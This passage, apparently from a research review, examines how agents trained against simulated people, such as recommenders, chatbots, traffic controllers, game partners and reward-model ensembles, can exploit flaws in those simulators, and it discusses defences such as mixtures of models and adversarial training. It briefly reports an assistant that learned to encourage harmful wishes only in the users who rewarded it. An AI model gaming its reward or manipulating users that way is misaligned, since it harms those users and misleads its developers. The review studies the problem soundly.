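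The best response to the simple model is to sort tracks by the predicted chance that the listener will finish them, because the model's predictions don't depend on the order of the tracks. Researchers can rarely compare a trained agent with the true best response to its human model, but Tomasi and colleagues could do so in simulation and with real listeners.

The simulated comparison used a public dataset of 160 million Spotify listening sessions. In each test, the policy received five tracks from a session as context and ordered the remaining 15. The sequential model then predicted how many of the 15 a listener would finish. The average prediction was 0.98 for a random order, 1.94 for the trained agent and 2.46 for sorting by the simple model's predictions.

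When the sequential model replaced the simple one, the best response to the simple model did better than the agent, which had optimised less thoroughly. This suggests that the simple model had no serious errors to exploit, since its best response should have suffered most from them. However, both listener models learned from the same kind of data, so they could share errors. The agent also had its own weakness, since in some sessions the sequential model predicted that the listener would skip every track the agent chose.

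The live test lasted a week and covered 2 million users and 4 million sessions. Spotify randomly assigned users to its existing playlist system or to one of four alternatives: the trained agent, sorting by the simple model, a random order, or a ranking by how closely each track's numerical profile matched the listener's. The table compares the trained agent and the simple-model sorting with the existing system, with 95% confidence intervals.

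| Average per session | Sorting by the simple model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks finished | −2.9% (−39.4 to +33.6) | +10.2% (−26.8 to +47.1) |
| Share of started tracks finished | +10.0% (−6.5 to +26.5) | +5.4% (−14.8 to +25.6) |
| Skip rate | −5.5% (−18.8 to +7.8) | −7.8% (−23.5 to +7.9) |
| "MSP" per track | −14.0% (−27.9 to −0.1) | −5.6% (−20.7 to +9.4) |

Tomasi and colleagues aimed to show that their agent was statistically indistinguishable from the existing system, and it was. But the intervals are wide enough that the agent could have cut the number of finished tracks by a quarter or raised it by almost half, so the test rules out little besides a severe drop.

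The drop in MSP in the last row may reveal a problem with the reward. The paper does not define MSP, but it probably stands for milliseconds played. If so, people listened to each track for less time when the system sorted by predicted completion, even though they may have finished a larger share of the tracks they started. Short tracks are easier to finish, so a reward for completion favours them. That would be a badly specified reward rather than exploitation of the listener model, since real people also finish short tracks more often. The drop could also be chance, because the interval barely excludes zero and MSP is one of several measures.

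### How well simulation predicted the live result

Tomasi and colleagues report a strong correlation between simulated and live scores. The random order scored lowest in both, followed by the profile ranking. The agent and the simple model's ranking scored highest, and their simulated scores were almost the same. This is some evidence that the policies did not seriously exploit the simulator.

But the correlation is based on only four policies, and even a rough listener model should predict that a random playlist will do badly. Developers need simulation mainly to choose between good policies, and the live test could not distinguish the top two. The researchers also rescaled the simulated scores to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison can show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, but not whether it overestimates how many tracks real listeners finish.

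They then trained another agent with the sequential model. It scored higher in simulation than the other policies, and they used the correlation from the four tested policies to extrapolate its live score. They expected it to beat both the first agent and the simple model's ranking, but had not tested it on listeners.

This extrapolation is risky because the sequential model was used both to train and to score the new agent. It had been a held-out test for the four original policies, so the earlier correlation may not apply to the new agent.

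### Rating a chatbot on Alexa

Amazon's Alexa Prize, a 2017 competition for chatbots that could hold a casual spoken conversation, let researchers test policies on the public. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes a system entered in the competition, in which 22 programs each proposed a reply and an agent chose among them. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended.

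The simulated user draws on recorded conversations instead of writing its own messages. After the agent picks a reply, three small networks predict the purpose of the user's next message (one of ten, such as a greeting or a question about politics), its mood (one of three), and whether it is generic, which gives 60 possible combinations. The simulator then randomly picks a recorded conversation in which the user's latest message fits the predicted combination, and the agent continues from there.

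A side effect of this design is that a simulated conversation can jump from one real user's conversation to another's at every turn. But the design leaves less room for exploitation than a language model playing the user. The agent can't invent a strange message to exploit the simulated user, because it only chooses from the 22 programs' proposals, and every user message it receives was sent by a real person. The reward came from a separate network trained on about 200,000 crowdworker ratings of individual replies, so an agent could still exploit that network's errors.

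Serban and colleagues ran three live experiments over about three and a half weeks and collected around 3,000 user ratings. The most informative comparison is with a policy trained without a simulator. It was trained on recorded conversations and their users' final ratings with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Experiment | Trained with the simulator | REINFORCE, no simulator |
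|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| 2 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 |
| 3 | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

In the first experiment, the simulator-trained policy also beat four other policies, whose average ratings ranged from 2.74 to 2.86. Serban and colleagues emphasise this statistically significant win. But the top rating among six policies in one experiment is probably partly due to luck, and the policy's advantage disappeared in the two later experiments. The average of the three differences between the policies in the table, weighted by precision, is −0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Training with the simulator therefore produced a policy about as good as one trained directly on the recordings.

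Training with the simulator did not raise the policy's score in simulated conversations. Serban and colleagues started with a policy that had learned to predict the crowdworkers' ratings, then trained it further with the simulator. In 500 simulated conversations based on held-out data, the original policy scored −6.46 and the simulator-trained one −6.54, where higher is better. The researchers had warned that the second score might be inflated because the policy had trained with the same simulator, and they took its lack of an advantage as a sign that it had not overfitted.

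That is reasonable, but it also means that training did not measurably improve the policy's score in the simulator. Yet in the first live experiment, the simulator-trained policy scored 0.35 points higher than the policy it started from, so it had learned something the simulated score did not capture. It also used more specific language and stayed closer to the user's topic, which may be why people preferred it.

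### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In dense traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. A car that keeps a steadier speed and leaves a larger gap can absorb part of the wave and save fuel for the drivers behind. In November 2022, a consortium that included the University of California, Berkeley, and Vanderbilt University tried this with 100 specially equipped cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes five days of tests during the morning rush hour. According to *CIRCLES*, the project's official summary, the cars made up more than 2% of local traffic.

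*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controllers trained with reinforcement learning. Each controller trained in a single simulated lane, following a car that repeated a trajectory recorded on Interstate 24, with 24 IDM cars behind it. Log replay is less of a problem here than at a junction, because motorway drivers seldom react much to the car behind them.

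The researchers chose IDM parameters that made simulated drivers amplify waves as people do, and added random noise to start the waves. If the drivers had calmed the traffic themselves, the controller would have had nothing to learn. But the more strongly simulated drivers amplify a wave, the more fuel a controller can save by absorbing it, so the choice of parameters also affects the simulated fuel savings.

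Jang and colleagues also included safety measures that kept simulated cars from colliding. A controlled car could therefore brake abruptly without being hit from behind, even when an inattentive real driver might have hit it. The same flaw makes it look safe for the merging car to push in. Exploiting it would have helped the motorway controller less, because abrupt braking would have disrupted the smooth traffic the controller was trained to produce.

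### When other drivers take the gap

The simulator has only one lane, which creates another error that a controller could exploit. The controlled car can keep a gap open indefinitely, whereas on a real motorway drivers in the next lane move into it.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in simulation with a related controller. They trained it in one lane, then tested it with and without a lane-changing model fitted to data from Interstate 24. In that model, a larger gap in front of a car gives other vehicles more room to enter. The table shows how much fuel economy improved across all traffic when 4% of the cars used the controller, compared with traffic made up only of IDM cars.

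| Recorded trajectory | No lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many stop-and-go waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The controller still saved fuel in every case, but the largest gains shrank. On trajectory 5, the gain fell by half. When 10% of cars used the controller, the gain on trajectory 6 fell from 29.0% to 18.6%. Some of the reward in training therefore depended on gaps that other drivers would have filled.

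Any controller that smooths traffic by leaving gaps might lose some of its benefit when other cars move into them, whether or not it has learned to exploit the fact that gaps stay open in training. Lichtlé and colleagues used lane changes only for testing. Training a second controller with lane changes would help to show whether the first had learned to exploit their absence. If the second kept more of the benefit in the same test, the first probably had.

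Fixed rules made the controller brake if a cautious estimate of the time to a collision fell to 6 seconds, and speed up if the gap exceeded 120 metres or 6 seconds of driving, whichever was longer. The reward also penalised long gaps, since a car could otherwise save fuel by stopping or dropping far behind. But the rules still allowed a gap of 120 metres at 36 km/h, enough room for about five cars at the normal IDM driver's spacing.

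Many of the same researchers had already tested a controller on four Toyotas on Interstate 24, with seven human-driven cars collecting measurements. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *From Sim to Real* (2024) that the number of cars cutting in probably depends on the gap a driver leaves, so recordings by human drivers can't show how often cars will cut in front of a controller that keeps different gaps. In simulation, their controller cut fuel use by 16% for its own car and about 10% for the cars behind. They report that its behaviour on the road was robust to the simulator's simplifications, but a controller can behave as intended without saving the predicted amount of fuel.

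### What the highway test can establish

Not all of the 100 cars used a policy trained on simulated people. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a central planner that sent target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car that could use reinforcement learning, conventional optimisation or hand-written rules. A fleet-wide improvement in traffic could come from the planner or any of these types of controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence that even a single car with a hand-designed controller can reduce stop-and-go waves in dense traffic, so smoother traffic alone would not show that reinforcement learning had worked.

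The planner also received only average speeds for stretches of road several hundred metres long, about three minutes late. Lichtlé and colleagues' simulation included this delay, and the controller lost only a little of its benefit without the planner's information. On trajectory 6, for example, the gain fell from 20.0% to 16.9%. Late information therefore probably threatened the simulated savings less than drivers changing lanes did.

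Even in tests on real roads, researchers may calculate fuel savings with a model that estimates energy use from the recorded movement of cars. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that the project's estimates of energy savings rely heavily on the accuracy of such models. Testing with real drivers removes the IDM's errors from the result but leaves those of the energy model.

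The site was well suited to checking the driver model because almost 300 cameras along the motorway tracked more than 150,000 vehicles a day. With such recordings, researchers can count how often people cut in front of a controlled car and check whether the drivers behind it follow as closely as the IDM predicts. These measurements would be better evidence of exploitation than total fuel use, because they could reveal a simulated reaction that earned the controller reward but did not occur on the road.

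The controllers also adjusted only speed and did not steer, and human drivers supervised them. The test therefore gives little information about a policy that learns to merge or get through a junction, where an agent gains much more from a simulated driver's willingness to brake.

### Limits of sales, ratings and short trials

All of these live tests measure success by something easy to record. A purchase may end in a return, a finished track may have been playing to an empty room, and people who rate a chatbot may differ from those who leave without rating it. When the live measure is also the training reward, as with purchases at Taobao and completed tracks at Spotify, the test can show that a human model predicted the measure wrongly, but not that the measure was a poor goal.

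The tests were also short. A week is long enough to see whether listeners skip bad tracks, but perhaps not whether they tire of a recommender that keeps choosing the same kind of music. Five mornings gave commuters little time to learn that certain cars leave gaps they can cut into. If more drivers cut in once they noticed, the controller could lose some of the benefit it had in the first week.

Published field tests are also unrepresentative, because a company will usually try a policy on customers only after it has done well in simulation, and has little reason to write a paper if the trial then fails. Even if 20 companies each tested a policy exactly as good as their existing one, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would find a statistically significant improvement. Serban and colleagues did publish the experiment in which their policy fell behind, and Tomasi and colleagues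 published a result with no clear gain. But companies are least likely to publish a trial in which the policy had exploited its simulator so badly that they withdrew it after a day.

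## Intervention studies: training with many human models

If one simulated driver has a weakness that others lack, training with all of them should make the weakness less profitable. The developer assembles a set of human models $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and draws one at random for each episode. The agent then learns to maximise its average score over the set,

$$\bar{J}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, J(\pi; h_i),$$

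where $p_i$ is the probability of drawing model $h_i$.

The merging car from the earlier example, with the same rewards, could be trained with five driver models, one that yields 95% of the time and four that yield 70% of the time, as real drivers on this road do. Merging is worth +0.45 with the lenient model and −2.3 with each of the others, for an average of (0.45 − 4 × 2.3) / 5 = −1.75. A car trained with all five models learns to wait, which earns 0 and is the right choice on this road, while a car trained only with the lenient model would merge.

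If all five models yield 95% of the time, merging is worth +0.45 on average, so the car learns to merge, even though merging is still worth −2.3 with real drivers. The car learns this exploit no matter how much the five models differ in speed or following distance.

Averaging can also fail when only one model has the weakness. A trick that earns 20 points with one model and loses 1 point with each of the other four still earns 3.2 on average. An agent that can recognise the lenient model can also use the trick only with that model. A car that merges only in front of the lenient driver earns 0.45 in one episode out of five, or 0.09 on average, which is more than it earns by always waiting. The assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned such a policy, encouraging harmful wishes only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it.

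Simulated people can vary in how they write or in how they respond to the agent. Simulated customers might write in slang, in capitals or in perfect prose and still all accept the first offer. Varied writing reduces distribution shift by giving the agent practice at understanding different people, but a pushy agent gets less reward only if some customers refuse.

If training with many human models works, the agent should do better than a similar agent trained with only one when each is paired with a held-out human model or, more convincingly, with people. A lower training score is not evidence that the method worked, because the training set may just contain harder partners.

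### Several simulated diners

*One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) trained restaurant-booking agents with several user simulators at once, a method called MUST. Some simulators choose each move with hand-written rules (an agenda), and others with a neural network. Some put the move into words by filling in a template, and others by looking up a suitable sentence. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, lost 1 for failing and lost 0.1 for each extra turn.

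The mixed training used four simulators: both agenda-based ones in the table below, the network with templates, and one built on the language model GPT. The agent first trained on 40,000 dialogues, split equally among the simulators. After that, the program tested the agent with each simulator at regular intervals and gave more training time to the ones it did badly with. Each success rate in the table comes from 200 simulated dialogues, except those in the last column, which come from 50 dialogues with five volunteers.

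| Trained with | Agenda, templates | Agenda, looked-up sentences | Network, templates | Network, looked-up sentences | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 54.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 76% |
| Agenda, looked-up sentences | 96.0% | 90.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Network, templates | 30.5% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 34% |
| Network, looked-up sentences | 30.0% | 23.0% | 96.5% | 93.5% | not tested |
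| GPT | 60.5% | 51.5% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 58% |
| Mixture of four | 97.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 92% |

The agent trained with a mixture of simulators succeeded in 46 of 50 dialogues with people. The best agent trained with one simulator succeeded in 42, a difference that could easily be chance. The worst succeeded in 17, and that gap is far too large to be chance. Training with a mixture therefore protected the developers from picking a bad simulator, but it may not have improved much on picking the best one. With the three simulators that Liu and colleagues kept out of the mixture, the agent trained with the mixture averaged 94.7%, against 92.3% for the best single-simulator agent.

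The table also helps to separate the effect of users' wording from the effect of how they choose their moves. Agents trained with network-driven users succeeded only about 30% of the time with the agenda-based user that wrote from templates, even if they had trained on templates too. The way users chose their moves therefore caused the largest losses. Wording also mattered, since the success rate of the agent trained with the agenda and templates fell from 97.5% to 54.0% when only the user's sentences changed. These agents used a small network to understand language, so wording probably matters less for an agent built on a modern language model.

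Training with a variety of simulated users helped only when the mixture included the right kind of user. When Liu and colleagues left out the agenda-based user that spoke in looked-up sentences, agents trained with the other three succeeded with that user about 55% of the time. The agent trained only with the agenda-based user that spoke in templates succeeded 54% of the time.

Training with the simulators one after another also worked badly, because the agent forgot what it had learned earlier. After training with the two agenda-based users in turn, an agent succeeded with the second of them 93.0% of the time. Its success rate with that user fell to 59.5% after it trained with a network-driven user and to 47.5% after it trained with the GPT user.

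### Cooks of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a varied set of partners for Overcooked, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues used. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. It saves three copies of each agent: one before training, one at half the agent's final score, and one at the end. It then freezes these 96 partners and trains a new agent to play well with all of them.

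To find out which differences mattered, they removed the less skilled copies, varied the design of the partners' neural networks, or did both. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with two kinds of test partner.

| Partners in training | With a cloned human | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, varied networks | 9.9 | 8.4 |
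| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Most of the benefit came from training with partners of different skill levels. Fully trained partners may take different routes around the kitchen, but they all know what to do next, so the agent never learns to work with someone who stands still or fetches the wrong thing. Human players stood still for much of the game. The number of partners mattered less. Increasing it from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the cloned human from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8, a gain within the variation between training runs.

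The result held in a study with 114 human participants. Teams delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with an agent trained by self-play or one trained with a cloned human. Removing the less skilled partners from training significantly reduced deliveries with people too. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the one trained with a cloned human, though the evidence for this was weaker.

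These gains may have little to do with exploitation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because their training covered too few of the situations that can arise, a problem called distribution shift. For example, an agent may never have practised with a partner who stands in the doorway. Training with varied partners fixes this whether or not the agent had learned to exploit flaws in the human model.

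### Generated partners and the missing tomatoes

A set of separately trained partners covers a limited number of ways of playing. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) therefore trains a network to generate new partners. One part of the network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved. Another part predicts the player's moves from those numbers. Sampling new numbers produces a new partner, which may combine habits from several recorded players.

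Eighty people then played one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens. The researchers trained some agents directly with a population of partners, and others with partners generated from the same population. CoMeDi, one method for building a population, chooses partners that score badly with one another, so that they don't all settle on the same habits. Maximum Entropy Population training rewards the partners for behaving unpredictably as a group. The table shows the agents' average scores with people.

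| Source of partners | Kitchen 1: original partners | Kitchen 1: generated partners | Kitchen 2: original partners | Kitchen 2: generated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recordings of people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

Training with generated partners raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The best agent, trained with partners that were generated from the Maximum Entropy population and then adjusted towards human recordings, scored 91.1 in the first kitchen and 93.1 in the second.

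This agent's results also show a weakness of swap tests. With a held-out clone of human players, it did no better than the agent trained with a single cloned human, but with people in the first kitchen, it scored 91.1 and the other agent scored 53.5. Liang and colleagues explain that training with one clone lets an agent exploit such clones in general, so a test with another clone overstates how well it plays with people. They do not identify a move that worked on clones and failed with people, so the other agent's lack of practice with varied players could also explain the gap.

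In the second kitchen, an agent trained with a single cloned human scored 85.3, well above all three agents trained directly with populations. But Strouse and colleagues had found that Fictitious Co-Play beat training with a clone. Liang and colleagues used only 8 self-play agents instead of 32, which may partly explain why the results differ. The second kitchen also offered a choice that some populations never made.

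Players there could cook onion or tomato soup, and mixing the ingredients could ruin a dish. The CoMeDi population was varied in many ways, but all its partners shared the error that mattered here, which was never using tomatoes. The network had no tomato cooks to learn from, so the partners it generated didn't use tomatoes either, and the resulting agent scored only 34.7 with people. Yet *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, reports that in its own Overcooked test the method's agent outscored the average for an expert human partner.

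*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes the same problem with Fictitious Co-Play. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every self-play partner learns to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still collect tomatoes, and the trained agent then spoils the soup. More random starting points would not help, because the game's reward leads every partner to onions. The paper instead adds partners with other preferences, even ones that lower their score.

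### Searching for human-like personas

The easiest way to vary a user simulated by a language model is to change its instructions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for these instructions by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates up to ten personas for each customer-service task. The personas keep the customer's goal but change how the customer pursues it. For example, a persona may type in lower case, give only one detail per message or answer only the agent's last question.

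The search scores each version of the program in two ways. A classifier uses 19 measurements, such as message length and how often the customer objects, to estimate how human the simulated conversations look. A second score measures whether the personas together cover the range of behaviour in real conversations. In a blind test on retail conversations, annotators judged 80.4% of the persona-driven customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of ordinary simulated customers.

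The search can itself exploit the classifier, so the researchers added the coverage score, but this may not have fully solved the problem. On chats from WildChat, the classifier gave the personas an average 0.990 probability of being human, as high as for real people. But on a separate comparison of average behaviour, the personas scored 49.7 out of 100, while real people scored 81.4.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful conversations for the same amount of training, one with only ordinary simulated customers and the other with a mix of ordinary and persona-driven customers. On retail tasks with four difficult held-out simulators, the average success rate was 21.3% for the first copy and 25.0% for the second. Nearly all the gain came from a simulator that plays a confused customer.

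The two agents also served 36 people in 239 chats. Success rose from 29.5% to 36.4%, which the paper reports as a 23% relative improvement. If the chats are treated as independent, the 6.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, a drop slightly smaller than its margin of error. Both results are encouraging but compatible with no effect.

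The study's design may have favoured the persona-trained agent. Participants saw suggestion cards with one cooperative option and one resistant option, such as withholding a detail, so the cards encouraged some of the behaviour the agent had trained with. The agents also learned by imitating successful conversations, not by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore tests whether varied training helps with real people, but not whether it stops an agent from exploiting a simulator for reward.

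### Which differences between users help?

The persona experiment changed style and response together, so we can't tell which helped. Suh and colleagues found that adding random personas to a role-playing simulator did little to improve their assistant, perhaps because the personas changed how users sounded more than how they reacted. By contrast, the simulator from Phan and colleagues reproduces habits such as refusing to clarify, and agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across eight environments and with all nine held-out user models. That simulator also learned from human conversations, so the habits may not explain all of the improvement.

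Varying the simulated user's responses does not always help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removed part of the simulated user's reply before it reached the agent. Agents trained on a mixture of full and reduced replies, or moved gradually from one to the other, did no better with uninformative users than agents trained on full replies. The agents needed the missing information to earn the reward. If an agent can't recover that information by asking, no behaviour earns more reward than another, and the agent has little to learn. It learns more from a reluctant simulated user who eventually answers a good question.

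Researchers could also have different language models play the user. Zeng and colleagues, whose agent kept its skill better when the simulated customer was more random, leave this to future work. Two models from different companies will differ in the phrases they use most, so mixing them should reduce the reward an agent gets from a trick that depends on one model's phrasing. Mixing would do less to stop the agent from exploiting the cooperativeness that both models share. To separate these effects, researchers could train one agent with several models that all give in at the same point, and another with one model that gives in at varying points, then test both agents with people.

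### Ensembles of raters

The same remedy applies to synthetic raters. An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answer, and the developer has to decide how to combine their scores. Taking the average is the simplest rule. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_n),$$

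where $r_i$ is the score from reward model $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that five reward models each give an ordinary answer 6 points. One of them gives a strange answer 10, while the other four give it 3. The strange answer averages 4.4 and its lowest score is 3, so it loses whether answers are ranked by average or by lowest score. If the first model gave it 30 points instead, its average would rise to 8.4 and it would win under averaging, but it would still lose under the lowest-score rule.

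In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in an experiment like the one Gao and colleagues had designed. The cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-$n$ sampling. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that reward models pretrained separately made a better ensemble than models that shared pretraining and differed only in their later fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. But agents still found answers that every member overrated, such as lists. If all five reward models in an ensemble give 8 points to a list that people would give 5, the average is 8, the lowest score is 8 and the penalty for disagreement is zero.

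### Varied traffic

Developers of driving policies can vary both how simulated drivers move and whether they make room. *MAPLE* (2026) adds a reward for differences between eight simulated drivers, measured by features such as acceleration, the timing of lane changes and the time left before a collision. This encourages a mixture of cautious and assertive merging. But the reward favours differences among drivers who are safe and follow the rules, so it does little to produce inattentive drivers who fail to brake.

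*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) argues against undirected variety and focuses training on situations where the policy is uncertain. This should help in situations the car has rarely encountered. It is less suited to finding exploitation, because once the car has pushed in thousands of times and the other driver has always braked, the policy has little uncertainty left about the outcome.

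Tests need the same variety of human models as training. The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues places planners in aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed traffic, which can show whether a planner copes only with drivers who give way. Whether it would detect the merging car's flaw depends on how often the aggressive drivers don't brake even when a collision would result.

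## Intervention studies: training with adversarial or difficult human models

An agent trained on its average score over many human models can keep a trick that works on only one of them. Developers can remove that incentive by scoring each policy only with the human model it does worst with. The agent then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; J(\pi; h),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of human models that the developer allows. The result of this max-min objective depends heavily on how wide the set is.

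If the other driver yields with probability $y$, merging is worth an average of $11y - 10$ points to the merging car, and waiting is worth 0. Suppose a developer's driver model yields 95% of the time, and the developer allows for an error of three percentage points either way. Even if the other driver yields only 92% of the time, the lowest rate in that range, merging is worth 0.12 points, so the car merges. If real drivers yield only 70% of the time, the range was too narrow to include them, and the car loses 2.3 points per merge on average.

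Suppose the developer allows any yielding rate from 50% to 100%. With the worst allowed driver, who yields half the time, merging is worth −4.5 points, so the car always waits. On a road where drivers yield 95% of the time, waiting gives up an average of 0.45 points per junction, a loss that the transfer gap doesn't show.

An even wider set can make the objective useless. If the set includes a driver who rams the car even while it waits, both actions score −10 in the worst case, so the objective provides no basis for choosing between them.

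### Trusting the model part of the time

Instead of choosing a hard boundary for the set, a developer can trust the fitted human model only to a certain degree. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, worked out such a method for poker, which they call a restricted Nash response. On each hand, the opponent follows the fitted model $h_{\text{fit}}$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The agent doesn't know which of these is happening, so it maximises

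$$p\,J(\pi; h_{\text{fit}}) \;+\; (1-p)\,\min_{h} J(\pi; h).$$

This gives the best response to the model when $p = 1$ and an equilibrium strategy when $p = 0$. The equilibrium strategy protects the agent against a perfect opponent but doesn't use the model. If the worst driver the merging car could meet never yields, the car merges only when $p$ is above about 96%.

The opponents in the experiments were poker programs, not people. To model a program, Johanson and colleagues typically watched it play five million hands of two-player Texas hold'em and counted how often it folded, called or raised in each situation. They assumed it would call in any situation they had never observed. They then computed a best response to the model and a restricted Nash response, choosing $p$ so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 units per hand against the latter. A unit is a thousandth of a small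 bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units per hand. The table gives the winnings for five of the seven programs they modelled, with averages calculated from their results.

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against seven others | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average against seven others | Near-equilibrium player: against that program |
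|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

The best responses were brittle. All six best responses to other programs lost to A60, a player so weak that the right strategy wins over 2,000 units per hand from it. The restricted responses won less from the program they were designed for but did not lose on average to the others.

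Whether to use a model depends on how likely it is to be right. The near-equilibrium player won an average of 59 units per hand from programs other than PsOpti4. By these figures, the restricted response to PsOpti4 is a better choice than the near-equilibrium player if the opponent is PsOpti4 more than about 31% of the time. The plain best response is better than the near-equilibrium player only if the opponent is PsOpti4 more than about 69% of the time.

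The restricted response also worked well when the model was slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program. The best response to S1399 won 75 units per hand from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. Johanson and colleagues also built players that chose among four stored responses during a match. Against two programs they had not modelled, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium player, while the player with best responses did poorly.

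This method suits poker better than driving or conversation. A poker opponent gains what the agent loses, and an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even in the long run against any opponent. Drivers do not want to collide, but a bad enough driver can hit any car, so no driving policy offers the same protection.

Using a single value of $p$ also assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere, although a model fitted to recordings is usually least reliable where the recordings are sparse. Johanson and Bowling address this problem in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, where they try to exploit what is known about an opponent while staying robust to inaccurate or incomplete information.

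### Searching for plausible movements that make a robot fail

Nearly any robot that touches people will fail if the person is determined to defeat it, so the worst conceivable human is a poor model to train against. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for plausible human movements that hurt the robot's performance. In its simulated task, a robot arm attached to a seat scratches an itch on a person's arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. Both gain reward for scratching the right place and lose reward for contact anywhere else.

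The researchers trained robots with one simulated person until they succeeded nearly every time. They then froze each robot and trained new simulated people to maximise

$$-J(\pi; h) \;-\; \lambda\, D(h \,\|\, h_{\text{train}}),$$

where $D$ measures how easily a classifier can distinguish the new person's movements from those of the original simulated person. With $\lambda = 0$, the new person simply sabotages the robot. With a very large $\lambda$, the new person moves like the original. Repeating the search with many values of $\lambda$ gives a curve showing the worst damage at each level of plausibility.

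The search found many failures at intermediate levels of plausibility, where the classifier mistook 40% to 80% of the movements for the original person's. He et al. then had eight novices use two of the robots in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. At the same level of plausibility, the search found more damaging movements than the researcher or any of the novices did. The researcher could send one robot into an unstable spin by extending an arm, and this robot was also the less robust of the two according to the search.

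Training the robot further on the failures reduced the area under the curve (lower is better) from 0.630 to 0.473, and the robot still succeeded every time with the original simulated person. Randomising the simulated people during training reduced the area to 0.584 but cut the success rate to 83%. PALM, which learns from a range of simulated people, raised the area to 0.668, although He and colleagues write that the existing methods improved robustness.

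The comparison favours the robot trained on the failures because the same kind of search produced both its extra training cases and its test cases. Behaviour also counts as plausible only if it resembles that of the simulated person, whose movements came from training alongside a robot rather than from recordings. If real people hold their arms differently, the search may classify an ordinary posture as implausible. The tests with people used only robots that had not trained on the failures.

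### Traffic that attacks the trained car

Driving researchers can use recorded traffic to keep their adversaries plausible. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a network that has learned from real traffic proposes several paths for a car near the one in training. The ideal attacker chooses path $y$ with probability

$$P(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\; e^{-J(\pi;\,y)/\tau},$$

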